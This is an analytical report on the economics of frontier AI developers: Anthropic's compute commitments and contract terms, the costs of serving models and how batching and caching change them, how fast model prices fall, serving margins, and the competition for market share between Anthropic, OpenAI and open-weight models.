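Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in the November amendment, substantially all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Payments on the rest continue until 2045. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and the sum due within a year to $70.7 billion.

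The first public version left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts and got very different totals. Reuters had reported $518 billion from a confidential draft in September, Fortune counted between $542 billion and $567 billion, and MarketWatch reached as much as $807 billion. These sums mix firm minimums with ceilings and estimates, and Anthropic kept signing new contracts. The official total also omits some deals. Hindustan Times lists a further $125 billion to $150 billion of spending on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD, neither of which carries a fixed dollar commitment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for the payments outside the total, $150 billion to $175 billion.

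Anthropic can leave some of these contracts much more easily than others. Tom's Hardware went through the terms in the October version:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161 billion | Five years per lease | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
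| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Mostly only if Lambda fails to secure a site in time or misses deliveries |

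The contracts with Google and Amazon commit Anthropic to minimum purchases. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic's September draft: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Such commitments, which exclude equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in the November amendment. The smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda bill for capacity only as they deliver it or face delivery deadlines, so Anthropic bears less of the risk of delays.

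SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, is Anthropic's most flexible large supplier and also a direct competitor. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, so payments over the 90-day notice period would total roughly $9 billion. SpaceXAI can also give notice, so a competitor could withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing within three months. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop competing models too, and Anthropic warns investors that these companies' interests may differ from its own.

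In the September draft, Anthropic described about 80% of the $518 billion as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The same percentage may not hold for the $895 billion. The seven contracts in the table total about $640 billion, and the terms of the remaining $250 billion or so could raise or lower the percentage.

Suppliers help to finance some of the commitments. In one deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will make up the difference between the equipment's resale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding, which could cost it about $43 billion. Under a separate agreement, Anthropic may cover some lease payments with notes that Broadcom can convert into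 shares. The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets.

The payments look manageable for the coming year, mainly because of Anthropic's cash. The $69.8 billion due by September 2027 is about $2 billion more than the company would take in over four quarters at its third-quarter rate, and it has other costs to pay. But The Tech Portal notes that it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised more when it listed its shares on 19 November. The payments then rise to an average of about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, well above what Anthropic currently takes in. Any pressure they put on decisions about releasing models would come from those later years.

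### Staff, partners and stock

Anthropic's operating costs were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, and compute made up a little over half of that. Sales, marketing and partner fees took about $3 billion, since almost half of the company's revenue came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. The remaining $5 billion or so covered staff, stock awards, offices and everything else. Anthropic's headcount grew by around 170% in a year, to about 5,300 at the end of September.

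The smaller developers also spend more on compute than on staff. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, staff accounted for about 15% of spending at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai, while R&D compute accounted for 45% and 59%.

A developer can pay researchers in stock instead of cash, but existing shareholders bear the cost because each new share reduces their stake. Anthropic has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding, equal to about 13% of its shares after the listing, and has set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new stock plan. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that reflects the rising value of notes that convert into its shares, not payments to suppliers or staff.

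### OpenAI's reported accounts

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, so its accounts are known only from press reports. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises an audited statement for 2025 that the technology writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its $6 billion of stock awards that year would be about 18% of those costs if the accounts include them in full.

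Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. If Microsoft's portion includes the 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly shares with it, about $14 billion remains, presumably spent mostly on computing. This roughly matches press reports collected in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), which put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at more than $15 billion, about three times the 2024 level. The match is worse for 2024, when the same reports imply a bill of about $5 billion, because Denain and Wu attribute that much to R&D compute alone, not counting the compute used to serve models.

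OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026). Anthropic would spend about $29 billion that year if it spent only as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

### How fast total compute spending grows

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent roughly $22 billion on compute in the 12 months to September 2026 and owes more than three times that in the following 12, before any new short-term purchases, which suggests it is planning for growth close to its past rate. The comparison is approximate, because a company may pay for equipment in one year and record the expense over several.

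The cost of the most expensive final run has risen more slowly, at about 2.4-fold a year. If both trends continue, the largest run will be a shrinking share of a developer's spending. A regulator or rival who looks only at the cost of the final run will then increasingly underestimate how much money it takes to compete.

Growth of three- or fourfold a year cannot go on indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably still goes to uses other than frontier models, so frontier developers can grow for a while by outbidding other users for chips. Once they hold most of the supply, they can expand only as fast as the industry makes and installs new hardware. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that a large acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

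## What it costs to serve a model

Unlike research costs, serving costs recur with every request. The cost of each request depends mainly on how many tokens a chip can process in an hour.

### How a chip answers a request

The chip first processes the user's prompt, in a stage engineers call prefill. Because the whole prompt is available at once, the chip can handle thousands of tokens in parallel. It fetches the model's parameters from memory and applies them to all those tokens, which keeps its arithmetic units busy.

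The chip then generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In this stage, called decoding, the chip fetches the parameters from memory again for every new token and performs only about two operations with each parameter. Decoding speed is therefore usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor.

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. If it uses every parameter for every token, the chip has to read all of that to generate each token for a single user. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so that user would get at most 48 tokens a second, although the chip's arithmetic units could handle about 14,000.

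The cost of output follows from the speed:

cost per million tokens = price per chip-hour ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

A chip that costs $2 an hour and produces 100 tokens a second generates a million tokens for about $5.56. At 1,000 tokens a second, the cost is about $0.56. These speeds are averages over every hour the developer pays for, so leaving a chip idle half the time doubles the cost per token. Using the same chips for other work, such as running safety classifiers, also raises the cost.

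Processing a prompt costs much less than generating output, so developers charge more for output. An H100 running this model at 40% of the chip's eight-bit peak speed would process about 5,700 prompt tokens a second, at about $0.10 per million. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*.

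### Getting more tokens from a chip

The most important technique is batching, in which the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to produce the next token for many users at the same time. Memory limits the number of users, because the chip stores intermediate results for every token so far in each conversation to avoid recomputing them at each step. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, which is about the size of the model in the example, these results take about a third of a megabyte per token, or 3.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model takes up 70, so there is room for only three such conversations.

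With the chips' published memory sizes and speeds, the formula gives these costs for the example model at $2 per chip-hour:

| Set-up | Conversations at once | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, one user | 1 | 46 | $12.16 |
| One H100, memory full | 3 | 126 | $4.41 |
| One H100, half a byte per parameter | 13 | 560 | $0.99 |
| One H200, memory full | 21 | 725 | $0.77 |
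| Eight H100s sharing one copy of the model | 173 | 910 | $0.61 |

These are theoretical best cases, because real systems don't reach full memory speed and need some memory and time for other work. But the example shows that the same model on the same type of chip can cost 20 times as much to serve in one set-up as in another. Even in the cheapest set-up, the chips use only about 6% of their arithmetic capacity.

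Batching slows responses somewhat, because the chip has to read every conversation's stored results at each step. It also favours developers with steady traffic, who can keep their batches full. Some developers offer a discount to customers who can wait, whose requests help to fill quiet hours. Splitting a model across several chips leaves more memory for conversations but requires fast connections between the chips.

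A developer can also keep the stored results after a request ends and reuse them if the next request begins with the same text. This matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, such as running code and reading the result. An agent usually resubmits its entire history at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history reaches 100,000 tokens after 50 steps, but the agent has submitted about 2.5 million in total.

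Developers charge much less for this cached input. At the prices used in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026), it costs 20% as much as new input for the Chinese model GLM, 11% for Qwen and 3% for DeepSeek. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured the effect on coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. With the model set to reason only briefly, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the bill. Without the discount, the bill would have been about 3.4 times as large. Caching takes up memory that could hold other conversations, and it helps only up to the first point where the new text differs from the old.

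A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the chips have fewer to fetch. But all 671 billion of V3's parameters must still be in memory, and the tokens in a large batch need different parts of the model, so the chips end up fetching most of it. Such a model is therefore cheap to serve only when it runs on many chips and handles heavy traffic. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared what open-weight models cost to run on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. Mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at moderate and high scores, while models that use all their parameters for every token offered the best value at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so their design may not explain the whole difference.

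Storing each parameter at lower numerical precision, in half a byte instead of one, halves the data to fetch and frees memory for more conversations. Together, these effects make the H100 in the example more than four times as productive. The rounding can make the model less accurate, so the developer has to test it again after the change.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts two drafted tokens on average and adds one of its own, each pass yields three tokens instead of one. Done properly, this does not change the quality of the answers. Running the small model and checking rejected drafts takes extra arithmetic, so the method helps less when large batches already keep the chip busy.

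A developer can also serve a smaller model, either by distilling one from a larger model or by training it on far more text than its size would normally justify. Either way, the developer spends more on training to save on serving. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting serving compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. This saves money only if the developer expects a very large number of requests. Small models also tend to do worse on tasks unlike those in their training.

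Newer chips help most when they add memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but its memory is larger and faster. In the example, it produces almost six times as many tokens as a single H100, so even at $3 an hour, each token would cost about a quarter as much. Memory could therefore determine how much AI the world can run. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models.

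Developers rarely publish how much each technique saves, and most public measurements cover all of them together. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better models and methods, not counting cheaper chips, lowered the cost of reaching a given test score about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said both reductions came from a mix of lower prices and better efficiency, and that it had preserved its margins. These are a developer's claims about its own products, and they don't separate the cost of serving the models from the price customers pay.

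### Why a task can cost more as tokens get cheaper

The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and agents repeat that at every step. If the price per token falls tenfold but a better result takes 100 times as many tokens, the result costs ten times as much.

At the frontier, token use has grown faster than prices have fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a set of test questions rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. The effect was much smaller on their mathematics and software tests. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a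 set of visual puzzles.

The number of tokens needed for a task can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much.

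Customers also use more when prices fall. *The Harness Effect* (2026) argues that cheaper tokens justify using more of them on each task, and that total spending can rise even while the average task costs less.

A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues more optimistically that tasks cost more mainly because models now complete longer ones. It also argues that cost has not risen relative to human labour. For tasks at the limit of a model's ability, which it completes half the time, the post estimates that computing costs about 3% of what a person would. That figure covers only successful attempts. If failures are as common and cost as much, the cost per success doubles to about 6% of the human cost, before paying someone to check the work.

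### How fast prices fall

Published estimates of how fast prices fall range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year, largely because researchers measure different things. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarises an early series on the price per token at a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the cost of reaching a given test score, including every token the model uses. Gundlach and colleagues do the same with different data. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers.

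| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early series | A token from a model of equal performance | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a test score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A test score, using models that offered the best value when priced | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
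| Zhu | A token at constant ability, across models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40%, or 1.7-fold |

The wide range in the early series reflects differences between tests and between scores on the same test. Roodman's 13-fold average also covers very different cases. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes one of the most striking. In January 2025, o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004. The price fell about 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

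Costs in Epoch AI's data also fell more slowly over time, from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*. The later rate is equivalent to a little under fivefold a year, close to the lower end of the range from Gundlach and colleagues. Xataka reports that Epoch AI also warns that developers may tune models to do well on particular tests without improving them as much at real work. Where that happens, the real fall in cost is smaller than the measured one.

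Gundlach and colleagues estimated how the cost of achieving a given test score changed over time. They calculated each model's cost from the number of tokens it used and the cheapest provider's archived prices, leaving out models that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. Their estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but it came from only 13 price records and is consistent with no fall.

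To find out how much of this came from technical progress, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone with chips can serve, so competition should keep prices close to cost. Among these models, the price of reaching a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware leaves a fall of a little over threefold a year from technical progress. On the mathematics test, prices fell much faster across all models, which suggests that developers of closed models also cut their profit margins.

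Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a single measure of ability based on scores from 64 tests. Prices for the same models, tracked from month to month, fell only 7% a year, because developers seldom change a model's price once it is on sale. After adjustment for ability, the fall was about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, but customers got more for their money because new models were much better than the ones they replaced and cost about the same.

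The size of the adjustment depends on which tests are included. Six of the ten tests that anchor Zhu's scale showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Without those six, the estimated fall shrinks to about 30% a year, although the ranking of the models hardly changes.

Zhu's estimate differs from the others partly because Zhu measures the price of tokens, while Roodman, like Gundlach and colleagues, measures the price of achieving a given result. An index of token prices misses the saving when a newer model needs fewer tokens for the same task, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but had token counts from only one point in time, so the data can't show whether that price rose or fell.

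Zhu's index also differs in giving every listing equal weight, though customers may favour the models that offer the best value. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, the price at constant ability fell about 7-fold over the year with equal weights and about 21-fold when weighted by usage. That sample is too small to correct the main estimate, but it suggests that prices may have fallen faster for the models people used most.

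For work that a model can already do, a 5-fold to 10-fold yearly fall in the cost of a result is probably a better guide than the extreme estimates. At that rate, the cost would fall by a third to almost half in three months. If a developer delays a finished model for that long, buyers may be able to get the same ability elsewhere for much less. But the fall is uneven. Half of the total change in Zhu's index came in two months of 2025 when new models appeared, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. How much a developer loses by delaying therefore depends more on what rivals release in the meantime than on the average trend.

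### Anthropic's serving margin

Anthropic's accounts are the best public evidence of how serving costs compare with prices. In the first half of 2025, the company kept about 12% of its revenue after paying for the compute that served its customers. A year later, it kept 85%, according to Tom's Hardware. After also subtracting partner fees and marketing, it kept 66%, up from 2%. Including the cost of free Claude use, at the outlet's highest estimate, would lower the 85% to about 81%.

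The published list prices make such a margin plausible. Anthropic charges $20 for a million output tokens from Opus 5.5, so an 85% margin would leave $3 to cover the cost of serving them. At $2 per chip-hour, each chip would need to generate only about 185 tokens a second to keep to that cost. Anthropic doesn't publish its speeds, and discounts, cached input and the mix of models all affect the actual margin.

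Scarce capacity may make the margin look better than it would in a more balanced market. A company like Anthropic, with more demand than its compute can meet, has little reason to cut prices, can reserve its chips for the customers who pay most, and rarely leaves chips idle. It also spends less on serving than it would if it could meet all the demand. Tom's Hardware suggests that the shortage, as well as any efficiency gains, held down serving costs. Much of the compute in use also came from long-term contracts, which are cheaper than short-term capacity.

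Anthropic's compute spending rose from 48% to 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, an early sign of what happens when a developer buys more compute to relieve a shortage. Sacra, a research firm that analyses private technology companies, points out that the compute bill covers more than serving, so the serving margin can't be calculated from this figure alone. The margin would have stayed near 84% if serving took the same 27% of the compute bill as in the first half, but would have fallen to about 71% if serving took half the bill. Either margin would still be higher than OpenAI's serving margin of about two thirds for 2025.

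The serving margin also leaves out research, which accountants treat as a cost of developing future products, not of delivering the current one. This makes sense for deciding whether to serve one more customer, since answering another request requires no new research. But it makes the business look more profitable than it is, because a developer has to keep paying for research to have a model worth selling. After paying for all its compute, Anthropic kept about 45% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, before staff, partners and other costs.

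A high serving margin makes losing a customer expensive, because most of that customer's payments would have gone towards research and other fixed costs. But while demand exceeds capacity, the developer can sell the same chip time to someone else. Delaying a release then reduces revenue little in the short term, as long as enough customers still want the older models. The developer loses more if new capacity arrives and it has too few customers to use it.

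## How serving efficiency affects market share

A developer that gets more tokens out of each chip can use the gain to win customers in three ways. It can cut its prices. If its chips were already at capacity, it can keep its prices and serve people it had been turning away. Or it can serve the same customers with fewer chips and give the rest to its researchers, hoping that a better model will win customers later.

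Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour to serve its customers. The chips cost $1.75 billion a year and bring in $5 billion of revenue. Its engineers then find a way to double the number of tokens each chip produces.

| What the developer does | Tokens sold | Revenue a year | Chips moved to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its prices and serves customers who were waiting | Double | $10 billion | None |
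| Halves its prices, and sales double | Double | $5 billion | None |
| Keeps its prices and its sales | Same | $5 billion | 50,000 |

In a year, the 50,000 chips would give researchers 438 million chip-hours, slightly more than a training run of Grok 4's size takes at 35% utilisation. Using the chips this way costs the developer $5 billion in sales if customers are waiting for capacity, but only the $876 million it would have saved by returning them if nobody is waiting.

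The result of a price cut depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of one, as in the table, a company that cuts its price sells a larger share of tokens but earns no extra revenue.

### What price cuts bring in

On 30 July 2026, three weeks after launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI cut the price of the cheapest, Luna, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20% and left the price of the flagship, Sol, unchanged. Thubron reports in *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* that the company credited efficiency gains, including a 20% fall in serving costs after Sol rewrote some of the software that runs on its chips.

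A 20% saving can't cover an 80% price cut, so OpenAI must have had other savings or accepted a thinner margin. Competition probably played a part. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Explains Why It's Slashing AI Prices* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had permanently cut the price of its V4 models by 75% in May, and that the investor Michael Burry argued OpenAI was preparing for the next V4 release. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also describes pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models.

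The best public data on how customers responded come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. Luna and Terra were already half price there from 27 July to 14 August, so for most of that time customers paid 90% less than the launch price for Luna and 60% less for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use with that of the weeks before. Token use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 11% for Sol, which had no discount. The two discounted models' share of all tokens on the marketplace rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain came from other companies' models.

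At those prices, customers spent roughly 1.4 times as much on Luna as before and 2.2 times as much on Terra, but OpenAI may still have made less profit. If each token cost 20% less to serve, Luna's increased traffic took about 11 times as much computing as before. Assuming OpenAI bore the whole discount, its profit on Luna rose only if serving had originally cost less than about 4% of the launch price. For Terra, the threshold was about 36%.

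Some of the new customers stayed after the promotion ended. Over the next six days, about 32% of those who had used Luna or Terra during the promotion were still using them, and total use of the two models was 38% higher than during the promotion. But both models were only weeks old, so their use might have grown anyway, and customers on OpenRouter can switch more easily than most. The Paypers (2026) reports that OpenAI has told investors its price cuts raised usage and more may follow, but there are no public figures for the effect on its own sales.

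Price cuts raise total demand less than they raise an individual seller's sales. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared companies that serve the same open-weight model at different prices, to keep differences in quality from distorting the result. A seller that cut its price by 10% sold about 11% more tokens (an elasticity of 1.11). Some of that response was automatic, because OpenRouter's software can send requests to cheaper sellers. Much of it also came from customers switching sellers, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that total demand responds considerably less, at least in the short run. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi also estimates an elasticity of almost exactly one and finds that price explains only 18% of the variation in a given model's token volume.

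Open-weight models show that low prices can attract users but may not keep them. In 2025 these models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, but fell back to 25% in December, when a cheap closed coding model from xAI drew users away. By mid-2026, according to the investor Tunguz, they had 69.1% of the tokens that could be attributed to either an open or a closed model. Their prices had been low all along, so better models probably explain much of the later gain.

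### Sales lost to full capacity

In spring 2026 Anthropic could not meet demand. It capped usage at peak hours, and paying customers hit limits and outages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits, and that Amodei had signalled he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much compute.

OpenAI used this to its advantage with investors. In an April memo, which Kim obtained and reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, it called compute "a product constraint" and put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts, compared with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic. That month it also said that weekly users of Codex, its coding agent, had grown from two million to three million in just under a month. The timing is consistent with customers leaving Claude, but nobody has published how many did.

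Anthropic then rented capacity from SpaceX, which owns xAI. PitchBook (2026) describes a contract for more than 220,000 chips at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and estimates that leaving in an emergency would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The agreed payments have since more than doubled. Anthropic rented from a direct competitor and later bought expensive short-term capacity, which suggests it thought the shortage was costing it a lot.

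Anthropic grew despite its usage limits. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). It also overtook OpenAI that quarter, though OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had less compute. Doubling throughput is worth far more to a company when demand exceeds supply, as Anthropic said it still did in November, than when chips sit idle.

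### Whether freed chips lead to better models

Developers move chips between serving customers and research. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to a source cited by Axios. Its accounts also show how much compute efficient serving can free for research. In the first half of 2025, serving paying customers cost 88 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving would have cost $14.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute, including research.

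That comparison overstates the effect of efficiency, because the chip shortage also raised Anthropic's margin. It also doesn't show whether the research produced a better model. No developer has published a record of the chips it moved from serving to research after an efficiency gain and what its researchers achieved with them. In *Building abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes a cycle in which cheaper AI leads to wider use, which pays for research on the next models. This is the company's account of its own strategy, and it doesn't measure the effect.

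More research compute does not guarantee a better model, as the mixed reception of Grok 4 suggests. There is more evidence that a better model brings in customers. OpenAI told investors that its growth sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to The Paypers.

### Why expensive models keep their customers

Anthropic took the lead in revenue with some of the most expensive models on the market. Asianet Newsable reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the average cost of a task in its main index at $3.15 for Claude Fable 5, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Flagship prices have risen while prices for cheaper models have fallen. Tunguz (2026) notes that Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

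Friar's explanation, quoted in CMOtech, is that customers care about the cost of a finished job, including retries and the time people spend fixing mistakes. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but the arithmetic supports it. Fable 5 costs $3.12 more per task than DeepSeek's model. For a company whose staff cost $60 an hour, Fable 5 is cheaper if it saves them a little over three minutes of checking and correction per task.

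The value of a better model depends on the task. Demirer and colleagues found that, on OpenRouter, the models used for programming scored an average of 0.51 on an index of ability, compared with 0.32 for those used for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and only $0.16 for legal work, where mistakes can be expensive. As prices for a given ability fell during 2025, customers mostly moved to better models, and the average price they paid per token hardly changed.

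Market shares on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. The ten most used models in December accounted for about 60% of the marketplace's tokens. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none of them had been released in February. An earlier analysis of the marketplace, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that use of a new model rises fast and settles within weeks. Among companies, Anthropic reached a 50% share in early 2025, but by the middle of the year Google had overtaken it with just over 40%.

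Some of this turnover leaves rivals unaffected. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, and use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. Many customers also try other models without moving much of their work to them. By mid-2025, about half of the firms using Microsoft's cloud used more than one model in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of that half still did over 90% of their work with a single model.

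Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 is hard to interpret. According to thezvi, the appeal of Astra is part of the explanation, but Astra only reached customers in the last month of the quarter. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Anthropic's coding tools may be nearing saturation. A shortage of compute could also have held sales back. It seems unlikely that customers left in large numbers, since Financial Express reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

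### Who leads in revenue, users and tokens

The answer depends on what is counted:

| Measure | Leader | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | Anthropic | $11.6 billion, against $6.7 billion for OpenAI |
| Users, July 2026 | OpenAI | More than one billion active users |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, mid-2026 | Open-weight models, from several developers | 69.1% of tokens from models classed as open or closed |

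OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic, but most of them pay nothing. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, only about 50 million had a subscription, according to Thubron. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which provided about 80% of its revenue in October 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026* (2025), a Greek version of a Reuters report. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025) cites an estimate from the web analytics firm Similarweb that Claude's consumer traffic was about 2% of ChatGPT's in May 2025, before most of Anthropic's growth.

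Token counts favour cheap models because they ignore price. A million output tokens from Fable 5 bring in as much money as 100 million from GPT-6 Luna, the successor to the model that OpenAI discounted in July. OpenRouter's figures also leave out everything developers sell directly, including ChatGPT and most large business contracts. As of 2025, nearly half of OpenRouter's recent traffic was programming.

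Revenue is the best guide to who can pay for the next model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that sales across the generative AI industry were about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Anthropic had about 26% of that and OpenAI about 15%, based on their second-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Both shares are probably a little low because sales were rising throughout the quarter. You and Bye add that every other company devoted to developing models was earning less than $1 billion a year when figures were last available. That comparison excludes Google, which also sells many other products.

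The two leaders also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own cut. This difference explains at least part of a dispute over OpenAI's sales in September 2026. Early reports put them at nearly $70 billion a year, but OpenAI then told investors they were almost $50 billion. Both figures are annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

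A source told Reuters that the higher figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's method (*OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate*, 2026). *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that another source told CNBC the figure was $68 billion and included the gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships. *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (Business Today, 2026) instead reports that investors took $40 billion for August and added 70% growth, which also gives $68 billion.

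Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The two companies were roughly level in September if OpenAI's higher figure is a fair count by Anthropic's method, but Anthropic was probably well ahead if that figure was a miscalculation. The $50 billion figure is the safer one for what OpenAI itself records as revenue, but a proper comparison won't be possible until OpenAI publishes its accounts.

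### How long a cost lead lasts

Prices at the cheap end of the market converged within months of OpenAI's July cuts. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 both cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison. But Google was charging 15 times as much for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest of its new models.

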